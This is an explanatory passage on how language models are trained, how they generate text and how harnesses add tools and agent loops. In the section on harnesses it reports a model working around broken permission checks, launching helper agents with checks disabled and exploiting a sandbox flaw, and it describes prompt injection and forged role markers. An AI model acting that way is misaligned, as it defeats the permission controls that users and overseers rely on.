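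A low loss also doesn't determine what the weights look like. The network computes exactly the same function if we swap the two rows of W and the two columns of U, or if we double a row of W and halve the matching column of U. Training can reach many equivalent or nearly equivalent solutions, and the result depends on the random starting weights, the order of the data and the optimiser. No part of the procedure favours weights that people can interpret.

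Hinton ran into this in one of his first tests. He trained a network to copy a signal from one of eight inputs to the matching output through only three hidden units. He expected each hidden unit to be either on or off, because three such units have exactly eight combinations. The weights didn't have that structure, so he concluded that backpropagation wasn't much good, but then he looked at the error and found that it was zero.

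## What do the stages of training put into the weights?

Developers train a language model in stages. Every stage uses the gradient methods from the previous section, but the stages use different training material and sometimes optimise a different quantity. The first and longest stage, pretraining, produces a network that predicts text. The later stages turn that network into a model that answers questions, solves problems and calls tools.

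### Predicting the next token

For a text with the tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, the pretraining loss is

loss = -(1/n) × [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

Here p(t₂ | t₁) is the probability the network gives to the second token after reading the first. Nobody has to label the text, because each token is the correct answer for the position before it. This let developers replace small annotated datasets, each made for one task, with huge amounts of text from the internet (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*).

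Many kinds of learning can lower this loss. After "The keys to the cabinet", the word "are" is more likely than "is", so a network predicts better if it keeps track of the subject. After "The capital of Australia is", it predicts better if its weights store the fact. After "347 + 285 =", a network that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 number tokens has a loss of 6.9, while one that can add has a loss near zero. Most of the 810,000 possible additions of two three-digit numbers are rare or absent in the training text, so a procedure for addition lowers the loss on more of them than a memorised list does.

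A model can also lower the loss without learning the procedure, by memorising common sums and guessing the rest roughly, and gradient descent may stop there. Where the training text contains false statements, predicting them accurately also lowers the loss.

### Scaling laws

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power of the number of weights, as long as there is enough data. Ten times as many weights multiplied the loss by about 0.84. In 2022, DeepMind fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of weights, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

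loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Multiplying N by ten cuts the second term by slightly more than half, and multiplying D by ten cuts the third by slightly less than half.

The 2020 fit implied that most additional computation should go into larger models, and OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion weights on only about 300 billion tokens. The 2022 fit instead implied that weights and tokens should increase together, at roughly 20 tokens per weight. DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better than DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many weights and had used about as much computation.

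Developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per weight. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the Allen Institute for AI on a fully open family of models, describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, or about 840 per weight for the version with 7 billion weights. The same computation could train a model with 45 billion weights on 0.9 trillion tokens. The 2022 formula predicts a loss of 1.98 for the small model and 1.97 for the large one. (DeepMind used different data and a different tokeniser, so these numbers illustrate the trade-off rather than predict Olmo's actual loss.) The small model needs less than a sixth of the arithmetic for each token it later processes, which easily makes up for its slightly higher predicted loss if many people use it.

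The formula also assumes that all the tokens come from the same kind of text, but developers now change the mixture during training. It predicts the average loss over all tokens. Addition problems make up a tiny part of ordinary text, so a model could learn to add with hardly any effect on that average.

### When the correct prefix gets in the way

During pretraining, the network predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have chosen others. Researchers call this teacher forcing. When the model writes a reply, it continues from its own tokens, and a common criticism is that mistakes then accumulate. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 200-token reply has an 87% chance of containing at least one error.

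In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out that this criticism assumes the network has learned to predict each token well. They constructed a task on which teacher forcing prevents the network from learning to do so. The input describes a graph in which several separate paths leave a start node, and the model has to write out the path to a given goal.

Suppose the paths from node 4 are 4-7-1-8 and 4-9-2-5, and the goal is 5, so the correct answer is 4, 9, 2, 5. When the network has to predict the 2, its input already contains the 9, so it can look up the only edge that leads onward from 9. It can predict the final 5 in the same way, and neither step requires the goal. The network needs the goal only to choose between 7 and 9, which requires tracing the path back from 5. It could have learned to do this partly from predicting the later nodes, but once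 it has learned the lookup, those predictions provide almost no further gradient. It then has to learn to trace the path from the choice between 7 and 9 alone, where a partly correct method does no better than guessing.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, the larger pretrained GPT-2 and a Mamba model on up to 200,000 graphs. The models learned to reproduce the training answers perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, with d paths, they found the correct path about 1/d of the time, no better than picking one at random. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed its path to the end, even if it led away from the goal.

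The models learned the task easily when they had to write the path backwards, from goal to start, because each step was then a lookup. In another version of the training, uninformative placeholder tokens replaced the correct prefix, so the network had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't fit even the training data.

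Later work suggests that the failure depends on how the data present the problem. In 2024, Arvid Frydenlund showed that models trained with teacher forcing can learn the task in some altered settings, and that training on the same graph with different goals helps. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that written intermediate steps can make hard multi-step tasks learnable. A model that first wrote the path backwards as a draft could then copy it in the right order.

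Another response is multi-token prediction, which trains the network to predict several future tokens from each position. Researchers at Meta reported in 2024 that a model with 13 billion weights trained this way solved 12% more problems on a programming test than a comparable next-token model. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with a version that predicts one extra token. These methods reduce the problem but don't remove it, because they still supply the correct prefix up to the current position and predict only a few tokens ahead. It is unclear how often ordinary text causes this failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that it affects story-writing, where an author may have to decide a character's backstory before writing the conflict that comes earlier in the text.

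### The order of the stages

Olmo 3's base model, the network before any fine-tuning, goes through three stages:

| Stage | Tokens | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | up to 5.9 trillion | A broad mixture of text |
| Midtraining | 100 billion | A smaller, more specialised mixture |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion (7B model) or 100 billion (32B model) | Material for handling inputs of up to 65,000 tokens |

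Supervised fine-tuning, preference learning and reinforcement learning follow. For the 7-billion-weight model, pretraining supplies about 97% of the base model's tokens.

Midtraining normally uses the same next-token loss as pretraining. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that Apple pretrained on 6.3 trillion tokens and then midtrained on another trillion, with less low-quality web text and more code and mathematics.

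The boundary between base training and fine-tuning has become less clear. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), from the company Zyphra, describes a midtraining stage of 1.2 trillion tokens consisting mostly of long worked-out reasoning. Zyphra also included some of this reasoning in every pretraining phase, so the base model had already trained on many worked solutions before fine-tuning.

### Supervised fine-tuning

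A base model continues text. Given the question "What is the capital of Australia?", it may write more quiz questions, because lists of them are common on the internet. For supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts paired with good responses written by people or a stronger model. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it usually counts only the response tokens. The model learns to answer in the intended format, follow instructions and call tools.

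A model's performance can depend heavily on which parts of its training text count toward the loss. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) tests this for midtraining on records of AI agents at work, which contain both the agent's actions and the output of its tools. After identical fine-tuning, the model scored about 10 percentage points lower on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, when the midtraining loss had included the tool output.

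The amount of data varies enormously. *Instella* (2025), a report on another fully open model, describes a fine-tuning mixture of one billion tokens for long inputs, while Zyphra used 660 billion tokens for ZAYA1-8B.

### Learning from human preferences

People often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write a good one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect such judgements and use them to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r. A common loss for the reward model is

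loss = -log σ(r_preferred - r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(-x)).

The loss is 0.693 if both responses get the same score and 0.127 if the preferred one scores 2 points higher. Developers then train the language model to write responses with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed copy of the model. Instella's developers applied DPO only to texts up to 2,000 tokens long and found that it improved results on much longer texts too.

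This stage mostly changes the model's tone, the length and helpfulness of its answers, and which requests it refuses. The score reflects which answers raters liked, and those aren't always correct. A rater who doesn't check the facts may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and training will then favour confident wrong answers.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

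For some tasks, a program can judge the model's answers by comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution, for example, or by running tests on generated code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this an improvement over human feedback because it needs no raters. But people or other models still have to produce the problems and the checks, and many tasks, such as writing a considerate letter, have no reliable check.

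The training material here is a set of problems without model solutions. The model writes its own attempts, the checker gives each a reward r, typically 1 or 0, and the software tries to raise the average reward. It can't send a gradient back through the checker, because a tiny change to a weight doesn't smoothly change which tokens the model picks. The policy gradient avoids this difficulty. ("Policy" is the general term in reinforcement learning for a system's way of choosing actions.)

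The expected reward is the sum of p(y) × r(y) over all possible responses y. The gradient of p(y) equals p(y) times the gradient of log p(y), so

gradient of expected reward = average of [r(y) × gradient of log p(y)],

where the average is over responses that the model itself samples. Since log p(y) is the sum of the log probabilities of the response's tokens, ordinary backpropagation can compute its gradient. A response with a reward of 1 thus has the same effect as a fine-tuning example that the model wrote itself.

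Developers usually compare each reward with those of other attempts at the same problem. In GRPO, a widely used method, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula as

advantage = (reward - group average) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant. The advantage takes the place of r in the policy gradient.

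The small network from earlier sections gives its three tokens probabilities of 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155. Suppose the checker accepts only token 1, and four samples are tokens 1, 2, 2 and 3. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the advantages are 1.73 for the correct sample and -0.58 for each of the others. Averaged over the four samples, the gradient for the logits is (0.433, -0.289, -0.144), and a step in that direction makes token 1 more likely. In a long solution, every token gets the same advantage, including those in a useless detour on the way to a correct answer.

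The method is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from samples it generates with its current weights, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it learns from text that somebody else wrote. Training software often makes several updates with one batch of samples, so the later updates use samples from slightly outdated weights. Methods such as PPO and GRPO therefore limit how much one batch can change a token's probability. Rounding differences between the sampling and training software can also make the model that generates samples differ slightly from the one being trained.

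On-policy learning works poorly on hard problems. If every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards equal the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, a group of eight attempts has about a 97% chance of containing no correct solution.

The effect on behaviour can still be large. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied GRPO to Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, and tested it on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. Its average response doubled in length to about 6,500 tokens, and it wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, up from 0.3.

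### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning may teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may only make the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find occasionally. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts at a problem has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning only improves reliability, the trained model's advantage over the original should disappear as k grows.

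*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models with up to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the original 32-billion-weight model was ahead by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

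Lucky guesses could explain such results in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because the code had to pass every test. Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained models' reasoning was already likely under the original models, but they compared the probabilities on only two problems.

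*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model got right only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved 23.5% of them at the first attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. These problems are fairly easy, so the result is weak evidence about the hardest ones. In another experiment, 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper describes as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

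To find where the improvement occurs, Zhang and colleagues sampled from the original model but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. The first choices differed at about 4% of positions, and using the trained model's token there recovered 90.5% of the improvement.

| Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.26% | 61.64% |
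| After reinforcement learning | 19.77% | 61.40% |
| Hybrid | 18.98% | 67.50% |

The trained model's lead was gone at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but its choices were hard to imitate with simple rules. Making the original model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain, while forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut its accuracy to 4.5%. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model which word to choose in a given context. At 256 attempts, the hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the original model could be chance. The hybrid also has to run both models for every token.

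Cai and colleagues provide evidence for the other side. They looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then trained it with GRPO. They repeated this three times. Across five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

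This shows that training that includes reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves, but the new ideas may have come from the teacher's solutions rather than from reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues compared their models with the original models and with models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and these comparisons can't separate the two effects. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raises pass@k even at large k.

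### Combining known skills

A model might also gain an ability by combining skills it already has. Park, Kaur and Arora studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025). After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with structures it had not seen. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. A 4-billion-weight model trained on these pairs solved 69.4% of chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% when trained on the separate problems. For a 30-billion-weight model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%.

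Other results are less encouraging. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately mostly failed on problems that needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) may partly explain why results differ. Reinforcement learning improved results on problems with three to five parts when supervised fine-tuning had included two-part problems. It brought no improvement when fine-tuning had included none, even though the model had the individual skills. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier study in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills.

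On this evidence, ordinary reinforcement learning mainly improves reliability, and it can extend a skill to longer or differently structured problems if the model already succeeds sometimes. For problems the model never solves, training needs another source of help, such as a teacher's solutions or easier intermediate problems. The pass@k studies used models with at most 32 billion weights, so they don't show what much larger training runs can achieve. Reinforcement learning may also have less to add if midtraining has already supplied a trillion tokens of worked reasoning.

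Greater reliability alone can make new tasks feasible. An agent that must get 20 steps in a row right succeeds 12% of the time if each step is 90% reliable, and 82% if each step is 99% reliable.

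## How does a trained model generate a reply?

To write a reply, generation software runs the trained network over and over, adding one token each time.

### The loop

1. The software converts the prompt into tokens, and the network processes all of them in one forward pass, which engineers call prefill.
2. The software takes the logits at the last position, which score every candidate for the next token.
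3. It turns these logits into probabilities and picks a token.
4. It appends the token to the sequence and runs the network again to get the next logits.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it picks a special token that marks the end of the reply, or until the reply reaches a length limit.

The model can process a 1,000-token prompt in a single pass because all its tokens are known in advance, but it takes 500 passes to generate a 500-token reply because each pass needs the token chosen just before it.

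The weights stay fixed during this loop while the input grows. The model gives different probabilities after "The capital of Australia is" and after "The capital of Australia is Canberra" only because the input is different. A badly chosen token becomes part of the input to every later pass. The model can't delete it but can later write a correction.

### Choosing a token

After its training step, the small network's logits for the input (1, 2) are about (1.41, 0.70, -0.03), which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.578, 0.285 and 0.137. The simplest way to choose a token is to pick the most probable one every time. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that text produced this way was too predictable compared with human writing. Most systems therefore adjust the probabilities and then draw the token at random according to them.

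The software can adjust the token probabilities by dividing every logit by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. A T of 0.5 doubles the differences between the logits, which raises the probability of the most likely token, and a T of 2 halves the differences.

| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Tokens kept by top-p at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.770 | 0.187 | 0.043 | 2 |
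| 1 | 0.578 | 0.285 | 0.137 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.457 | 0.321 | 0.222 | 3 |

As T approaches zero, the leading token's probability approaches 1, so "temperature zero" means always picking the top token. (In practice replies can still vary at this setting, because of effects in the lower layers.)

The other common adjustment removes unlikely tokens. Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability, including the tens of thousands that make no sense in a given place. If the probabilities of these tokens add up to 1% at each step, a 500-token reply will contain about five of them. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) defines two remedies. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Either way, the software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to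 one.

With a threshold of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities of the small network's two most likely tokens add up to 0.863, so the software keeps the third token. At a temperature of 0.5, they add up to 0.957, so the software drops the third token and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.805 and 0.195.

A fixed k keeps too many tokens in some contexts and too few in others. "The capital of Australia is" may have only one sensible next token, while "My favourite" may have hundreds. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, which introduced top-p sampling, reports that the method usually keeps between one and a thousand tokens. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Claude models typically use a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, which removes only the least likely tokens, whose combined probability is at most 1% or 0.1%.

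*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why this works. A network like GPT-3 computes 50,257 logits from a vector of 12,288 numbers, so it can't set each logit independently, and some tokens get more probability than they should. The researchers prove that discarding all tokens below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could really come next. The threshold may also remove rare tokens that would have been acceptable.

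### The KV cache

In the loop described so far, every pass processes the whole text again. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, the network would process 624,750 tokens in total. With a KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, it processes 1,499.

The cache relies on causal attention. An earlier token receives no information from later ones, so its keys and values in every block stay the same as the text grows. The new token needs its own query and the keys and values of every earlier token. The software doesn't have to keep old queries, because each one was used only to compute its own token's vector.

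The saving in arithmetic costs memory. Take a design with 80 blocks, each with 8 key-value heads of width 128, and 16-bit numbers. Each token then needs

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes,

where the first 2 is for keys and values and the last is for the two bytes per number. A text of 100,000 tokens takes up about 33 gigabytes. If the design had 64 query heads and each had its own keys and values, the figure would be 262 gigabytes, which is a strong reason to let query heads share them.

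The software can't know in advance how long a reply will be. If it reserved space for 100,000 tokens and the text ended after 2,000, it would waste 98% of the space. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) introduced a method that divides each cache into small blocks, stores them anywhere in memory, and tracks their locations. With blocks of 16 tokens, each text wastes space for at most 15 tokens. *Does Execution Require Target KV Fidelity?* (2026) describes this method as a common basis for serving software.

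The software can recompute everything in the cache from the text and the weights. When a user stops typing for a while, a server can delete the cache and rebuild it later by running prefill again. *LLM Inference Serving* (2024) describes a system that avoids this repeated prefill by moving idle caches to slower memory.

### Serving many users at once

Batching uses the arithmetic capacity that a single user's request leaves idle. Suppose the design above has 70 billion weights, taking up 140 gigabytes, and runs on a GPU that reads 19.2 terabytes per second from memory. If those reads are the only limit, a user with 2,000 tokens of text gets about 136 new tokens per second.

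With 32 such users in a batch, the GPU still reads the weights once per pass, but it also reads 32 caches, or 21 gigabytes. Each user gets about 119 tokens per second, 13% fewer than a single user would, while the total rises 28-fold to about 3,800. Longer texts reduce the gain from batching, because each user needs a separate cache. If all 32 users had texts of 100,000 tokens, the caches would take up more than a terabyte, over seven times as much as the weights.

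Replies in a batch end at different times. With continuous batching, the software fills each free place with a new request immediately instead of waiting for the longest reply to finish. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimates that continuous batching and the divided cache together let a server produce two to four times as many tokens.

### Speculative decoding

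Batching produces more tokens in total, but each user still waits for one pass per token. Speculative decoding reduces the number of passes by letting a small, fast model guess several tokens ahead. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, give the procedure:

1. The small model writes a draft of, say, five tokens.
2. The large model processes the whole draft in one pass, as it would a prompt, and gets its own probabilities at every position.
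3. The software checks the draft in order. If the small model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the software keeps the token when p is at least q, and otherwise keeps it with probability p/q.
4. At the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to p - q, counting only the tokens for which this is positive. If it rejects nothing, it draws one extra token from the large model's probabilities.

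In an example using the small network, the version before the training step can be the draft model and the version after it can be the large model.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft probability q | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 |
| Large model's probability p | 0.578 | 0.285 | 0.137 |
| Chance of keeping the token once drafted | 1 | 0.675 | 0.881 |
| Probability that it is drafted and kept | 0.422 | 0.285 | 0.137 |
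| Probability that it is the replacement | 0.156 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.578 | 0.285 | 0.137 |

The totals match the large model's probabilities exactly for any draft model. A token's chance of being drafted and kept is the smaller of p and q. The replacement step adds p - q wherever that is positive, which brings the total to p. A poor draft model therefore makes generation slower but doesn't change the distribution of replies. An individual reply can still differ from the one the large model would have produced alone, because the software uses its random numbers differently.

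If the software keeps each drafted token with an average probability α, independently of the others, and the draft has γ tokens, one pass of the large model yields on average

(1 - α^(γ+1)) / (1 - α) tokens.

With α = 0.8 and γ = 5, this is 3.69 tokens, for about 1.63 times as much arithmetic as ordinary generation. The extra arithmetic adds little time when the chip is mostly waiting for data from memory, so the method helps less in large batches, which already keep the arithmetic units busy. Leviathan and colleagues used it to run a translation and summarisation model with 11 billion weights two to three times as fast. Translation was still 1.25 times as fast when the draft model was just a table of which token tends to follow which.

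### Reasoning tokens

Because the number of blocks is fixed, a single pass can't complete a calculation that needs more dependent steps than the blocks can carry out. The model can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result. That result enters the bottom of the network as a token in the next pass, so all the blocks can work on it again.

Fleuret gives an example with the base version of Llama 3 8B. Someone makes 53 pancakes, eats 5, gives away 7 and makes 26 more. When asked for the answer directly, the model gave 27. When the prompt continued with "Let's proceed step by step", it wrote the running totals 48, 41 and 67, and got the right answer. Writing out the steps gives the model more computation. Fleuret points out that each small step is also easier to predict, because the training text contains more examples like it.

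Reasoning models do this without being asked, because reinforcement learning has trained them to work through a problem at length before answering. Many products hide this text and let the user choose an effort setting that affects its length. Reasoning tokens take as much time and memory as any others. At 136 tokens per second, 10,000 of them take more than a minute to generate, and they add 3.3 gigabytes to the cache in the design above.

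### Accuracy and the number of tokens

Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026), in *PetriBench*, tested models on puzzles in which counters move around a network according to fixed rules. One type of question asks for the fewest moves needed to reach a goal, another whether the system can get stuck. Random guessing scores about 25%. On the hardest of three levels, the share of correct answers depended heavily on the effort setting for some models and much less for others:

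| Model | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.3% | 59.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.3% | 31.5% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.1% | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.6% | 55.0% | 56.5% |

The same label can mean very different numbers of tokens for different companies' models, so the rows are more informative than the columns.

Extra tokens help only if the model uses them for useful steps. Learning to do this is probably part of what reinforcement learning provides. When Koussios and colleagues switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning mode and asked the model to write out its steps instead, it scored 25.7% on a sample of the puzzles, compared with 54.3% when reasoning at medium effort. Some of the written solutions were as long as the reasoning they replaced, but they often stated intermediate results without working them out.

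Other tasks show smaller gains or none. *ReasonLab* (2026) found that switching reasoning on greatly improved results on multiple-choice questions, but that larger token budgets added little. At medium effort the models used only 7% to 20% of the tokens they were allowed, so a higher limit could hardly have made a difference. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, GPT-5.6 Terra used 12% more tokens at high effort and scored 1.0 point lower, a difference that could be chance. Combining the results of three separate runs tripled the cost and didn't help noticeably either.

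Too much reasoning may even lower accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two 32-billion-weight models on 60 competition problems, allowing between 500 and 16,000 tokens per problem. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. Both models are small and old by current standards, so the location of the peak is weak evidence about newer models.

Models reason at greater length on harder questions, so lower accuracy with longer reasoning doesn't mean that shorter reasoning would have worked better. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% on the easiest puzzles to 5.7% on the hardest, although the models wrote several times as many tokens on the hard ones. Comparing effort settings on the same questions removes the effect of difficulty. When Koussios and colleagues corrected for differences between models and questions, longer answers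 were generally no more likely to be right, except when the task was to find the fewest moves.

The software around the model, called the harness, can also matter more than the effort setting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on a set of unfamiliar interactive environments. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum, so the score did not rise steadily with effort. With a harness that preserved the model's earlier reasoning between requests, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

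### Generation by diffusion

Many image generators use diffusion, which refines a whole picture in steps instead of adding one piece at a time. In the training process Fleuret describes, the software repeatedly adds a little random noise to real images until nothing recognisable is left. If each step keeps 99% of the signal, only about 0.004% remains after 1,000 steps. The network learns to undo a single step, given the noisy image and the step's number.

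To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly:

new image = old image + f(old image, step number; w) + a little fresh noise

The first steps produce vague structures that depend on the random starting noise, and later steps build on them. The weights stay fixed here as well, and each step updates the image, much as a language model extends its text. These networks also consist mainly of matrix products, so they run on the same chips and kernels and are trained with the same backpropagation.

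Text needs a different kind of noise, because a token can't be slightly wrong the way a pixel can. A common method hides random tokens during training and teaches the network to fill them in. Generation starts with every token hidden, and each step fills in some of them. A 512-token reply might take 64 passes instead of 512. But each pass processes all 512 positions, so the total is 64 times what a causal model with a cache would process for the same reply. Attention also runs in both directions, so filling in a later token changes the keys and values of earlier ones, and an ordinary KV cache doesn't give exact results.

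Filling in several tokens at once can produce words that don't belong together. If a two-word city name could be "New York" or "Los Angeles", choosing each word independently can produce "New Angeles". Using more steps reduces such errors but takes more time. Speculative decoding can combine the two approaches by having a diffusion model write a draft and an ordinary language model check it. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) cites two methods that use diffusion this way.

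## What does the software around the model add?

Generation software can run a trained network to continue a text, but it can't open a file, look up the time or keep any information after the sequence ends. The surrounding software, called the harness, adds these abilities by controlling what goes into the token sequence and what happens to the generated text.

### A chat is one sequence

The software joins the separate messages of a chat into a single sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each message starts and ends. Suppose a developer has written the instruction "Answer in one sentence" and a user asks "What time is it in Canberra?" The sequence starts with a marker that opens the system instructions, followed by the developer's sentence and a closing marker. The user's question comes next, between its own opening and closing markers, and the sequence ends with a marker that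 opens the model's reply. The model then generates one token at a time until it produces a closing marker. If the software ignored that marker and kept going, the model might also write the user's next question. When the user replies, the software appends the new message with its markers and runs the network on the longer sequence.

Each marker is a token with its own row in the embedding table. The software should never produce a marker token from text that a user types, even if the user types the marker's exact characters. Otherwise a user could close the message early and add forged system instructions.

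The architecture gives system instructions no priority, because attention handles their tokens like any others. The model learns the roles during fine-tuning, from many conversations in the same format. The loss usually counts only the reply tokens, so the model learns to write replies and to treat the other parts as given. Developers can also include conversations with conflicts, such as a system instruction to discuss only cooking and a user who asks about tax, and reward replies that follow the system instruction.

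The result is a learned tendency, so it varies between models and can fail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products built on one model, reports that safety instructions in the chat app's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. The model was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompt instructions to state falsehoods when it judged the harm to be low. Text from web pages and files enters the sequence too, and a command hidden in it can work like a user's request. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

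### A tool call, step by step

The weights can't contain the current time, so the model in the example needs a tool.

1. The harness includes a description of each tool in the prompt. Here it describes a tool named "clock" that takes the name of a city.
2. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as `{"tool": "clock", "city": "Canberra"}`, followed by a marker that ends its turn.
3. The harness reads this text, checks that the model may use the tool, and runs an ordinary program that looks up the time.
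4. The harness appends the program's output, "14:05", to the sequence, between markers that label it as a tool result.
5. The network runs again on the longer sequence, and the model writes "It is 2:05 p.m. in Canberra."

A missing bracket in step 2 could make the request unreadable. The generation software can prevent this with constrained decoding, or structured generation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists it among the decoding methods. Before choosing each token, the software sets the logit of every token that would break the format to minus infinity. If the format ruled out token 1 in the trained small network, the other two tokens would get probabilities of 0.675 and 0.325. A request generated this way would have the right format but could still name the wrong city.

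The model's request is only text until the harness acts on it, so the harness is a natural place to check permissions. It can refuse to delete files or ask the user first. These checks are ordinary software and can have faults. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1's outputs, it found rare cases of the model working around broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching helper agents with the checks disabled. These cases occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs. In an outside test, the model also used a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment around it, to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach.

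### The agent loop

An agent is a model in a harness that repeats these steps until the model outputs no more tool requests. Each result can change the next request. For example, if a programming agent runs a test that fails, the harness adds the error message to the sequence, and the model can use it to correct the code.

In Anthropic's tests on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and research tasks, the models averaged roughly 20 to 26 turns of the loop per task. The benchmark offers more than 600 tools across 32 applications.

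Long loops would require a lot of computation without the KV cache, which can be reused only while the start of the sequence stays the same. If the harness changes an early message, the server has to recompute the keys and values of everything after it.

### Retrieval, memory and compression

A company's documents may run to millions of pages, far more than a model can take in at once. With retrieval, the harness searches them and adds only the most relevant passages to the prompt. A common method uses a separate network to turn each passage into a vector in advance. When the user asks a question, the harness turns that into a vector too and picks the passages whose vectors have the largest dot products with the question's vector. The model can answer from these passages even though they weren't in its training data. If the search misses the right passage, the model may invent an answer.

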